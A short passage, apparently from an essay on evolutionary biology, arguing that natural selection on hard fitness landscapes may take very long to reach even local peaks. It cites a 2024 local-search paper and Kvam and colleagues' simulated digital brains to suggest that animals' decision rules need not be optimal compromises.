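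These results also describe worst cases. If a mutation that helps in one genetic background never harms in another, any uphill search reaches the peak quickly. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) identifies a larger class of landscapes on which many, but not all, kinds of local search are quick. On harder landscapes, selection could act for a very long time without reaching even a local peak. Kvam and colleagues' digital brains in the hardest worlds were still growing after 10,000 generations. Selection may likewise still be improving an animal's decision rule, so the rule's faults need not reflect the best compromise between accuracy and computation.
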